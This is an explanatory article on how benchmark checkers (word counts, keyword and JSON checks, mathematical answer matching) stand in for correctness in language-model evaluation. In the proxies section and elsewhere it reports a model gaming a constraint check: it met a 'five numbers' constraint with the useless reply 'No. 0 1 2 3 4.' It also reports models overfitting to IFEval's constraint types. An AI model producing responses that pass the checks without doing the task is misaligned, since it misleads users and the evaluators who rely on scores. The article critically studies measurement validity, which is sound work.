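# Constraint checks and answer matching as proxies for correctness in language model evaluation

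## What the checks measure and what they are taken to measure

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a method of grading the responses. People or another language model can do the grading, but most benchmark designers give at least part of the job to a checker (often called a verifier), a short program that returns pass or fail by fixed rules. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares a response with a stored answer, while 17.1% used a language model as grader and 13.0% used human ratings.

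Two kinds of checker produce many of the scores that developers publish for new models. One tests whether a response obeyed a countable constraint, such as a word limit. The other tests whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the stored answer. The scores are usually called "instruction following" and "mathematical reasoning", but those abilities include much more than the checkers test.

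### A word limit and a cookie problem

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. In one prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and adds "Use less than 487 words." The request is the task the user wants done, here identifying the builder, and the constraint is a condition on the form or content of the response, here the word limit. The checker only counts words, so it passes the sample response, which names John Gamgee, London and 1876 in far fewer than 487 words. It would also pass a response of the same length that named the wrong builder, or the single word "Nobody". It does not check whether the response gives the three labelled items, although that demand also looks like a constraint.

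The mathematics problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with worked solutions, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She has 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. This is the reference answer, which is stored with the problem and treated as correct. In answer matching, a program extracts the final answer from a response and tests whether it equals the reference answer. A response that simply adds 4 and 2, ignoring the dozens and the 16 people, also ends in 6 and passes.

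Readers of the scores see neither program. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval from the research institute Ai2. Explaining why, Ai2 (2026) wrote that a helpful model "follows instructions exactly" and that the test shows whether a model can keep track of what a user is asking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which now reports IFBench separately from the company's main index, describes the scoring as "extraction and rule-driven assessment". xAI's Grok 4.3 leads the results on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%. This means that the model's responses passed the rule-based checks about five times in six, but a buyer who reads the figure will probably conclude that the model does what users ask that often.

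Artificial Analysis describes AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers, as a test of "olympiad-level mathematical reasoning". A score of 90% means that 27 of the 30 final answers were correct, but readers have to assume that the reasoning behind them was sound.

### Proxies and construct validity

A pass rate on word limits is a proxy, a measurable quantity that evaluators use in place of the one that matters. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) distinguish constraint satisfaction from response quality. Constraint satisfaction is the share of constraints that a checker passes, or the share of prompts for which it passes every constraint. Response quality is how well a response answers the request, as rated by people or by a model judge (a language model that grades responses). Successful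 instruction following requires both. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis and several developers' technical reports assess it using only constraint satisfaction on IFBench.

Psychologists call intelligence and personality constructs because nobody can measure them directly, as one can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its users say it measures. A spelling test, for example, has high construct validity as a measure of spelling but low construct validity as a measure of literary talent.

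Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, which makes it easier to see where validity is lost. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but have reservations about stretching the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". The same scores can therefore support the first claim without supporting the second. This fits a view of validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick advanced in 1989, which *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) presents alongside two rivals. Messick held that validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement to a particular interpretation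 and use. On this view, an IFBench score can be good evidence that a model meets countable conditions but poor evidence that it is helpful.

To test validity statistically, researchers check whether scores correlate with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). IFBench shows why discriminant validity is weak evidence on its own. Ai2 reports that in May 2026 the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6% on it, against 82.9% for the leader Grok 4.20, even though Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index. Ai2 takes the mismatch as a sign that IFBench measures something other benchmarks miss. That may be right, but a test that rewarded a narrow, useless habit would also disagree with the overall index. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by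 checking whether IFBench scores agree with independent measures of whether responses do what users asked.

### Counting a checker's errors

A false positive is a response that passes the check but fails the standard the check is meant to measure. IFEval's lenient scoring mode can produce one because it also checks each response with the first line removed, in order to ignore openings such as "Sure, here it is:". A response slightly over a word limit may then meet the limit. A false negative is a response that meets the standard but fails the check. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that ends in "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours".

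Precision is the share of passed responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the checker passes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, 500 of them correct, and the checker passes 430 of the correct ones and 4 of the others. Precision is then 430 out of 434, or about 99%, and recall is 430 out of 500, or 86%. The model would score 43.4%, though half its responses are correct. These counts are invented, but Huang and colleagues measured similar rates for three popular answer-matching programs on mathematics problems, with precision above 99% and average recall of 86%.

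Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, put the same errors in terms of probabilities. Let r\* be 1 if a response deserves a pass and 0 if it does not, and let r be the verdict that the checker returns. The false positive rate is ρ⁺ = P(r = 1 | r\* = 0), and the false negative rate is ρ⁻ = P(r = 0 | r\* = 1). If a is the true share of correct responses, the expected score is

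a(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − a)ρ⁺.

In the example, ρ⁺ is 4/500, or 0.8%, and ρ⁻ is 14%, which gives 43.4% again. The rates also show why precision measured on one set of responses may not hold on another. With the same ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ but only 50 correct responses in 1,000, the checker would pass 43 correct responses and about 8 incorrect ones, and its precision would drop to about 85%. A checker with near-perfect precision on a strong model's responses may have much lower precision on problems that the model mostly gets wrong.

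### Two kinds of failure

All of this arithmetic depends on r\*, and someone has to decide what a response must do to deserve a pass. Gupta and Joshi remark that this "is already a choice". The checker was right to pass the response that added 4 and 2 if the standard is a correct final answer, but the pass was a false positive if the standard is valid reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues were using the stricter standard in 2021 when they warned of false positives from solutions that sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A checker's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard was used.

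A check can fail in two ways. A *checking error* occurs when the program gives the wrong result for the narrow property it tests, such as reporting that a response broke the word limit when it did not, or that two equal numbers differ. A *validity gap* occurs when the result is right but the property tested is not the one that matters to the person reading the score.

Checking errors tend to come from minor formatting differences. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model obeys but puts the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type cause a character-by-character comparison to fail. In an audit of mathematics checkers, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) traces most of the errors to details such as a trailing full stop or a newline. It also finds that a model's measured accuracy depends on how the evaluator configured the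 checker, which papers almost never report. Programmers can fix many of these errors by changing the checker to strip the asterisks and ignore the newline, then running the test again.

Making a checker more accurate does not close a validity gap. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with an added constraint to include exactly five numbers, and the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The checker correctly passed this response because it contains five numbers, and a more accurate counting program would pass it too. Model judges rated the response's quality at 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's response to the same request without the constraint.

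Formal proof shows that a check can be free of errors and still fail to establish correctness. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines software repairs that come with a machine-checked proof that the repaired code meets a written specification. Such proof checkers make essentially no errors. In one episode, though, the specification covered only two of the three cases that the repair had to handle, so the proof passed even though the repair was wrong. *SWE-Proof* calls the result "a smaller claim, correctly proved". Similarly, a word count can establish that a response meets a length limit, but not that the response is correct.

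Checking errors and validity gaps also require different evidence. To find checking errors, researchers have people judge a sample of responses on the same question as the checker and compare the verdicts. To find a validity gap, they need evidence from outside the checker, such as ratings of response quality, inspection of the reasoning, or success at a real task. The two problems can mislead a reader in opposite directions, and the score alone doesn't show how large either effect is. The answer-matching programs that Huang and colleagues tested nearly always err by rejecting correct answers, so they understate how many final answers a model got right, but a reader who takes the score for a measure of reasoning may still overrate the model.

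A failed check is usually more informative than a passed one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats checkable constraints as necessary but not sufficient for a good response, so breaking one is reliable evidence of a bad response. This inference holds only where checking errors are rare. At a recall of 86%, about one correct answer in seven fails. The people interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) seem to read benchmarks in roughly this way, since a poor score was more likely to make them reject a model than a good score was to make them accept it. However, researchers tended to accept a higher score as sufficient proof of a better model, while product and policy staff, who had to deal with the consequences of a release, wanted more evidence.

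### Why evaluators chose rules

Rule-based checks became common despite these gaps because the alternatives also have flaws. Human rating is slow, expensive and inconsistent. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, had experts compare pairs of documents from their own occupations. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so one comparison per task across its 220 public tasks takes more than 220 expert hours, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Chat responses take less time to read, but raters still disagree. Zhou and colleagues point to instructions such as "write with a funny tone", which two sensible raters may judge by different standards without either being wrong.

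Model judges cost far less than experts, but irrelevant cues can sway them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, changed the order of two responses, padded one of them, added fake citations and rewrote answers in an emotional tone. Changing the order hardly affected the verdicts of language models from 2026, but other cues still misled them. A newer and cheaper type of judge, which returns a probability for each option without writing any text, did worse. The accuracy of a typical one fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone. Still, judge bias is a somewhat weaker argument for rules than it was in 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds almost no preference for longer answers in 21 model judges, though it used only one test. Evaluators still have to test a judge for biases before relying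 on it, and perhaps again with the next model version.

A rule-based check gives the same result for the same response every time, and anyone can read the code, find a mistake and publish a correction. It also costs almost nothing to run, which matters when Artificial Analysis runs each model on 294 IFBench prompts five times, producing 1,470 responses per model. Developers can use the results directly as training rewards, without paying anyone to label responses.

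Zhou and colleagues openly restricted IFEval to instructions "amenable to objective verification of compliance", although their paper's title refers to instruction following in general. Some of these instructions have practical value. A program that expects output in JSON format will break if it receives a paragraph of prose, however well written, and a user with a hard word limit can't use a longer answer.

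Answer matching is even stronger evidence in mathematics, because a correct final answer is hard to reach by luck. A blind guess at an AIME problem, which has a thousand possible answers, has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The cookie problem can be solved by a lucky shortcut, but most hard problems have no shortcut so readily available, so a long run of correct answers is real evidence that a model can solve such problems. Answer matching at least tests what the user asked for, though it leaves doubt about how the model got there. Passing a word limit gives no comparable evidence, because a constraint check can return a correct pass without testing whether the response answers the user's question.

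## How a program decides that a response obeyed its constraints

A constraint check pairs an instruction to the model with a function that tests whether the response complied. IFEval supplies both for 25 types of constraint. Zhou and colleagues call these "verifiable instructions" and chose them because they were easy to check or common in real use. Four types concern keywords (including certain words, avoiding others, and using a word or a letter a given number of times). Four set a length in words, sentences or paragraphs, and six concern format, such as a title in double angle brackets or output in JSON. The other eleven include writing entirely in capitals, using no commas and ending with an exact phrase.

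Each type is a template with blanks, so "Answer with at least {N} words" becomes a constraint once somebody fills in the number. Attaching such sentences to requests at random causes trouble. One constraint may demand five paragraphs while another allows fewer than 20 words, and a model that always sees the same wording may learn the wording instead of the constraint. Zhou and colleagues therefore built their 541 prompts in four steps:

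1. They generated requests and appended one to three randomly selected constraints to each.
2. They used few-shot prompting, in which a language model sees a few worked examples before the real input, to find illogical prompts, and removed them.
3. They used the same technique to rephrase the remaining prompts, so that "write 450 to 500 words" might become "your response must contain 450 to 500 words".
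4. They read the rephrased prompts one by one and edited them by hand.

The last step matters because, for most constraint types, the checker doesn't use the prompt. It uses a stored label and a few parameters, such as "number of words, less than, 487". If the rephrasing had changed "at least 300 words" to "about 300 words" and nobody had noticed, the checker would have tested a different constraint from the one the model was given.

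### Counting words, finding keywords and parsing JSON

Google published the checkers' code, and other benchmarks reuse it. *MathIF* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which adds such constraints to mathematics problems, includes a lightly edited copy that anyone can read.

The word-count checker splits the response into words, counts them and compares the total with the threshold. It supports only two comparisons, "less than" and "at least". Under "less than 487 words", a response of 486 words passes and one of 487 fails. The IFEval paper also lists "around" a number of words as a possible constraint, but this code has no test for it.

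The keyword-frequency checker counts how many times the keyword appears in the response, ignoring case and including matches inside longer words. If a prompt asks for the word "art" at least three times, "The party started with a cart race" passes, because "party", "started" and "cart" all contain "art". If the prompt asks for "art" fewer than three times, the same sentence fails. The forbidden-word checker in the same library matches only whole words, so a ban on "art" would not catch this sentence. The flaw in the keyword-frequency checker probably changes few verdicts, since IFEval's keywords include words like "correlated" and "experiencing", which rarely appear inside longer words.

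To check for JSON, the program strips surrounding spaces and the backticks that mark a code block, then runs a standard parser on the rest. If the parser reports an error, the response fails. One IFEval prompt asks for an advertisement for a more comfortable diaper, with the entire output in JSON. An empty pair of braces or the number 7 would pass this check, because both are valid JSON.

Some of the other checkers are more lenient than the wording of their constraints. When a prompt says to answer with one of several options, the checker looks for any one of them anywhere in the response, so "My answer is yes. My answer is no." passes. When a prompt asks for two different responses, they only need to differ by one character. If the language identification software can't recognise a text, the language checker counts the constraint as met. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "very few instructions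 are 100% verifiable objectively and automatically".

### Four scores from one set of responses

A scorer can count prompts or constraints. The *prompt-level* score is the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint. The *instruction-level* score pools all the constraints in the benchmark and reports the share that the responses met. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, write the two as formulas for m prompts with n constraints each. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the response to prompt i meets constraint j, and 0 if it does not. Then

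prompt-level accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

instruction-level accuracy = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product in the first formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so one missed constraint costs the whole prompt.

A scorer can also be strict or loose about the text it tests. Strict scoring runs the checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring runs it on edited copies as well, and passes the constraint if any copy passes. The scoring script from Google Research (2024) uses three edits: delete every asterisk, delete the first line and delete the last line. The aim is to ignore bold type, greetings and sign-offs. Since the script can apply or skip each edit, there are 2³ = 8 versions:

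- the response unchanged
- without asterisks
- without the first line
- without the last line
- without the first and last lines
- without asterisks or the first line
- without asterisks or the last line
- without asterisks, the first line or the last line

Four invented responses show how far the scores can diverge. The constraints in the first row come from an IFEval prompt that asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The UK AI Security Institute quotes the prompt in the documentation for its version of the benchmark, Inspect Evals' *IFEval*.

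| Constraints in the prompt | Response | Constraints met, strict | Constraints met, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 words; no commas; at least three highlighted sections | A 320-word summary that meets all three, below a separate line reading "Sure, here is the summary:" | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| End with "P.S. I do like the cake" | Ends with that sentence, partly in bold | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
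| Fewer than 100 words; include "river" | A single paragraph of 140 words that mentions a river | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Fewer than 487 words | Three short lines about an ice rink | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Under strict scoring, only the last response meets all its constraints, so the prompt-level score is 1 out of 4, or 25%. The responses meet 4 of the 7 constraints, so the instruction-level score is 57%. Loose scoring raises these figures to 75% and 86%.

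Loose scoring fixes the false negative in the cake email but also creates false positives. If a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points and the model ends its response with a fourth, deleting the last line leaves three, so the response passes.

The summary of Raymond III is harder to classify. A person who wants to paste it into a document will drop the greeting, but "Sure," contains a comma, which the prompt forbade. It is also hard to classify a response that puts "Here is your advertisement:" above a block of valid JSON. Loose scoring passes the response, and a human reader would hardly mind the extra line. Strict scoring is right when a program will parse the output, because a program that expected JSON would crash on the first word.

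The script also tests each constraint separately, so different constraints can pass on different versions of the text. If the summary of Raymond III had only 296 words, the five-word greeting would bring the full response to 301, enough for the word count, and the version without the greeting would pass the comma test. Loose scoring would credit the response with both, although no single version meets both. A comment in the script reasonably describes the loose test as "an upper bound".

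The choice of score made a large difference. In Zhou and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-4's four scores ranged from 76.89% (strict, prompt-level) to 85.37% (loose, instruction-level), and those of PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, ranged from 43.07% to 59.11%. The percentages imply that 13 of GPT-4's 541 responses and 21 of PaLM 2 S's failed strict scoring but passed loose scoring. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of these strict scoring had wrongly failed and how many loose scoring wrongly passed. A score labelled only "IFEval" could be any of the four, or the "final accuracy" that Inspect Evals also reports, which averages all four and would be 61% for the invented responses.

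Prompt-level scores also depend on how many constraints each prompt contains. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all of them in 73% of prompts with three constraints and 35% of prompts with ten. Harada and colleagues tested this by attaching one to ten compatible constraints to each of 216 requests from IFEval. As the number of constraints rose, prompt-level accuracy fell for every model, while instruction-level accuracy stayed fairly steady. A lower prompt-level score on a newer benchmark may therefore mean only that its prompts have more constraints.

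### IFBench and the case for overfitting

By 2025, IFEval no longer separated the leading models well. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) observed that many models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They suspected that the models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than a general skill. This was plausible because developers commonly write synthetic training data to improve instruction following, and the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B says that the model's training data combined artificial requests with constraints from IFEval's list.

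Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types. They asked users of language models what constraints they had tried, wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying, and kept those that a short Python function could check. They attached most of the constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. These requests came from a part of WildChat that its creators had never released, so developers could not have trained on them by accident. A group of "custom" constraints came with their own requests, such as listing the start dates of Napoleon's battles in a fixed date format. The benchmark has 300 prompts, while Artificial Analysis runs 294.

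Models did far worse on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model from Ai2, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. A Qwen 2.5 model of similar size scored 74.7% and 31.3%. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the strongest models of the time, both scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues took the gap as proof that most models "strongly overfit" on IFEval's constraints, meaning that they had adapted to the test and could not apply the skill to unfamiliar constraints.

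The gap alone does not establish that, because Pyatkin and colleagues also set out to include challenging constraints. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, whether or not a model has seen either constraint before. The number of constraints does not explain the gap, since IFBench prompts have no more than two and IFEval prompts have up to three.

Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting to IFEval. Adding IFEval's constraint types to a model's training data raised its IFEval score but had much less effect on its IFBench score. In another experiment, they trained models on IFEval's constraint types with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the test's range. If they had simply learned to count sentences, the training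 range should have made little difference. Overfitting to IFEval is therefore real, but how much of the 50-point gap it explains is unknown. Measuring that would require new constraints that are as easy as the old ones.

A model with a high IFEval score may do worse even on familiar constraints when the request is harder than writing a blog post. *MathIF* uses 15 types of constraint, most of them close copies of IFEval's, and attaches one to three of them to each mathematics problem. Qwen3-32B got 70.00% of the answers right but met all the constraints in only 43.81% of cases. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a model trained for reasoning, got 67.62% right but met all the constraints in only 15.47% of cases.

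### Real requests with contrived constraints

Some IFBench constraints resemble things people want, such as a fixed template for the answer or a table of comma-separated values. Others require every word to have a prime number of letters, or the response to include at least ten palindromes or contain no spaces. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints "might sometimes seem unnatural or contrived". They say this is because they used only constraints that a program can check, while many of the constraints users set have no easily checked answer. A request such as "keep it suitable for a nervous patient" would therefore have been excluded.

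Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that IFBench "feels closer to real-world use" than earlier tests, and pointed to its casual, varied prompts. That description fits the requests, which people really did send, but it fits the constraints less well, because they were added to those requests. Ai2 argues that although each constraint may look arbitrary, together they reproduce a familiar situation in which a user asks for several things at once and one omission ruins the answer. IFBench adds at most two constraints to each prompt, so it reproduces that situation only in a mild form.

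### How quickly the scores rose

IFBench has continued to distinguish models for longer than most tests of its kind. Jackson said in May 2026 that most of the evaluations in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, stop doing so within about six months. IFBench, which the company had added to the index the year before and has since removed, still did. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 78.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%, a few points behind the leader, Grok 4.20.

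Jackson attributes the slow progress to laboratories putting most of their effort into coding and tool use, which rarely improves instruction following as a by-product. This would also help explain why scores cluster by developer rather than following the models' overall ranking. But the clusters might equally reflect which developers train on constraints like these, since Pyatkin and colleagues raised Tülu 3 8B's score from 28.9% to 45.9% by doing so.

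That same training took the model to 92.2% on IFEval, where small differences in score mean little. With 541 prompts and a true pass rate of 90%, the standard error of a prompt-level score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 541), or about 1.3 percentage points. Two models that score 91% and 93% could easily rank in the opposite order on another set of prompts. The checkers' mistakes also matter more when scores are high. If checkers wrongly fail 1% of responses, those mistakes make up only 2% of the failures for a model that fails half the prompts, but 20% for a model that fails 5% of them.

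### What the designers validated

Zhou and colleagues checked the prompts by hand, and the code comes with unit tests, which are short strings paired with the verdict the programmer expects. The tests from Google Research (2024) confirm that a seven-word string passes "less than 8 words", but they don't show whether a lone ampersand counts as a word. One string has 16 words without its ampersand and 17 with it, but the tests set the threshold at 16, where both counts give the same verdict. The tests for keyword frequency use "keyword", "Keyword" and "KEYWORD", but never a keyword inside a longer word, so they would not reveal the problem with "art". One response used to test the postscript checker jokingly gives the radius of a unit circle as 0, but it has to pass because it includes a postscript.

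Unit tests can show that the code does what its programmers intended in the cases they thought of, but not that people reading real responses would agree with its verdicts. Zhou and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings.

Pyatkin and colleagues had people check that every IFBench constraint suited its request, and looked through samples for prompts where a model could satisfy either the request or the constraint but not both. They also compared the constraint scores with ratings from another model, GPT-4.1, which rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the prompt with the constraint removed. The relation between the two varied by model. Of the four models they analysed, it was most positive for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which tended to obey the constraint at the expense of the request. Neither the human review nor the GPT-4.1 ratings show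 whether the programs checked the constraints correctly.

Harada and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a model judge, GPT-4o. On prompts with five constraints, prompt-level accuracy was 57.4% according to the checker and 81.5% according to the judge. On prompts with more constraints, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. They concluded that the judge inflates scores, which is probably true, since language models are poor at counting words. However, they had labelled the checker's verdicts "ground truth" in advance, so they counted every disagreement as the judge's mistake.

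Human raters would add nothing to a program's check for a ban on commas. But some IFBench constraints require a certain number of different people's names, alternating odd and even syllable counts, or a balance of statements, questions and exclamations. To check these, a program must recognise names, count syllables or classify sentences, and it can make mistakes in any of these tasks. Having people label a few hundred responses would show how often that happens, but none of the three papers reports such a test.

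## How a program decides that two mathematical answers are equal

To check a word limit, a program compares one count with one number. Answer matching is harder because people can write the same mathematical value in many ways. Suppose a problem asks for the diagonal of a square with sides of 2 cm, and the reference answer is `2\sqrt{2}`. A model's response ends:

> The squares of the sides add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so the diagonal is `\boxed{\sqrt{8}\text{ cm}}`.

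The notation is LaTeX, the typesetting language most models use to write mathematics, and `\boxed{}` marks the final answer by convention. The response is correct, since √8 = √(4 × 2) = 2√2, but its boxed text shares few characters with the reference answer.

### Extraction, normalisation and comparison

An appendix to *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a complete procedure for checking answers to MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers include fractions, roots, intervals and polynomials. Most answer-matching programs follow the same three steps.

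The program first extracts the answer by taking the contents of the last `\boxed{}`, here `\sqrt{8}\text{ cm}`. If there is no box, it looks for the phrase "the final answer is". It does not fall back on the last number in the response, since that would pass a response that broke off after "4 + 4 = 8" whenever the reference answer was 8.

Normalisation then rewrites both answers in a standard form. It removes units, degree signs, currency signs and the separators in large numbers, and puts fractions and roots into a single notation. The response's answer becomes `\sqrt{8}`.

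The program compares the answers in several stages, and a match at any stage is enough. The strings √8 and 2√2 still differ, so the program tries to read both as real numbers and accepts them if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁶. Both are about 2.828427, so the response passes if the program can evaluate square roots at this stage. If it cannot, it converts the answers into symbolic expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the result, usually with SymPy, a free algebra library for Python. The difference √8 − 2√2 simplifies to 0, so the response passes. The program abandons the symbolic test after five seconds because models sometimes write expressions that would take far longer to simplify.

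A response of 2.83 would fail because it is about 0.0016 too large. A teacher would probably accept it unless the problem asked for an exact value. The program doesn't use the problem's text, so it has to apply the same tolerance to every problem.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, maintains *Math-Verify*, the best-known library for comparing mathematical answers. According to its documentation, the program tries a list of extraction patterns, from most specific to most general, and prefers later matches in the response to earlier ones. It keeps the first match, in that order, that it can convert into a SymPy expression. It can also compare sets, intervals and matrices, and converts 10% to 0.1.

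Math-Verify's verdict can depend on which answer is the response and which is the reference. A response of (1, 2) passes when the reference is 1 < x < 2, but a response of 1 < x < 2 fails when the reference is (1, 2). Hugging Face designed it this way because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise pass by copying out the inequality it was given. The rule, which users can turn off, also rejects correct solutions written as inequalities.

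### How close is close enough

Numeric comparison needs a tolerance because computers round, and so do models. Let p be the number in the response and r the reference answer. An absolute tolerance δ accepts the response if |p − r| ≤ δ. A relative tolerance ε scales with the size of the answer:

|p − r| ≤ ε|r|.

Many programs combine the two. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, adapted from the checker for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, imports Python's `isclose` function, which accepts two numbers if

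|p − r| ≤ max(ε × max(|p|, |r|), δ).

The values of ε and δ vary considerably. The documentation for HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* gives a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸, with a much looser 10⁻³ for percentages. A response that gives 0.333333 for 1/3 is off by about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the tolerance in *Entropy Regularization* but outside both of HKUST NLP's general tolerances.

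A relative tolerance can let a checker accept wrong answers when the reference answer is a large whole number. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, independent researcher Esther Xin tested four checkers, one of which used a relative tolerance of 0.0001. If the reference answer is 10,000, that tolerance allows an error of up to 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, so 10,001 passes. If the reference answer is 9,000, the allowance is 0.9, so 9,001 fails. If the reference answer is 1,000,000, an answer can be off by 100 and still pass.

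Xin gave the checkers 1,287 answers that were wrong by exactly one. Three of the checkers rejected them all. The checker with the loose tolerance rejected every one where the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted the other 206. Its overall false positive rate of 16.0% therefore combines a rate of 0% for the smaller reference answers with 100% for the larger ones. This error would not affect AIME scores, because all AIME answers are below 1,000, but it could affect a counting problem whose answer is 25,200. According to a comment in the checker code of inclusionAI's AReaL training library, relative tolerance has a "significant impact" on results for GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. Programmers could avoid the problem by comparing whole numbers exactly.

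### Why no program can recognise every equal pair

Testing whether A equals B is the same as testing whether A − B equals zero. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no program can do this for all expressions built from a variable x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine, the exponential function, absolute value and the substitution of one expression into another. MathWorld describes the problem as "recursively undecidable", which means that any program will give a wrong answer, or no answer, for some of these expressions.

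The proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. This turns the question of whether an equation has whole-number solutions into the question of whether some function f ever falls below zero. The function f never falls below zero exactly when |f| − f is zero everywhere, so a program that recognised every expression equal to zero could tell which equations have whole-number solutions, which no program can do in general. Miklós Laczkovich later showed, in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, that it remains undecidable whether such functions have a root or take a positive value even without π in the expressions.

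Most reference answers in benchmarks are whole numbers, fractions, roots or polynomials, and programs can decide equality for all of these, which limits how much the theorem matters in practice. It still means that programmers can't remove every error by writing more rules, and that a checker needs a way to stop without reaching a decision.

One practical alternative is to substitute sample numbers for the variables and compare the results. The program in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which looks for algebra mistakes while a model is still writing, does this for both sides of an equation. It reports that the equation holds, fails or cannot be evaluated, or that time ran out. "Holds" means only that the two sides agreed at the sampled values. For example, √(x²) and x agree at every positive number but differ at every negative one. A benchmark normally allows only pass or fail, so a comparison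 that never finishes tends to count against the model.

### Rescoring 3,751 models

Until 2025, the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the most widely used public rankings of open models, matched answers far more crudely than this. It included MATH-Hard, 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the model had to copy their closing sentence: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The checker looked for that sentence, converted the answer with SymPy and compared it with the reference.

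After users complained, the company replaced the checker with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists examples of what the old checker had missed at each step:

| Step | Answer | What the old checker did |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | Found no answer, because the required sentence was missing |
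| Extraction | "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | Found no answer, for the same reason |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Kept only the 0 |
| Conversion | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | Could not read the intervals |
| Conversion | 100% | Could not read the percent sign |
| Comparison | 0.333333 for 1/3 | Did not allow for rounding |
| Comparison | k = 1 for 1 | Treated the two as different |

On average, the new checker credited each model with 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 percentage points. Scores on the algebra problems rose most, by 8.27 points on average, probably because their answers are often sets or matrices. The effect varied widely between models. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Nvidia's AceMath models rose to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking. In the overall ranking,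 which combines several benchmarks, the top four models kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more.

The old scores combined mathematical ability with a model's tendency to copy a sentence. A developer who needs responses in a fixed format might want to measure both, but readers would not have expected a column labelled "MATH" to do so.

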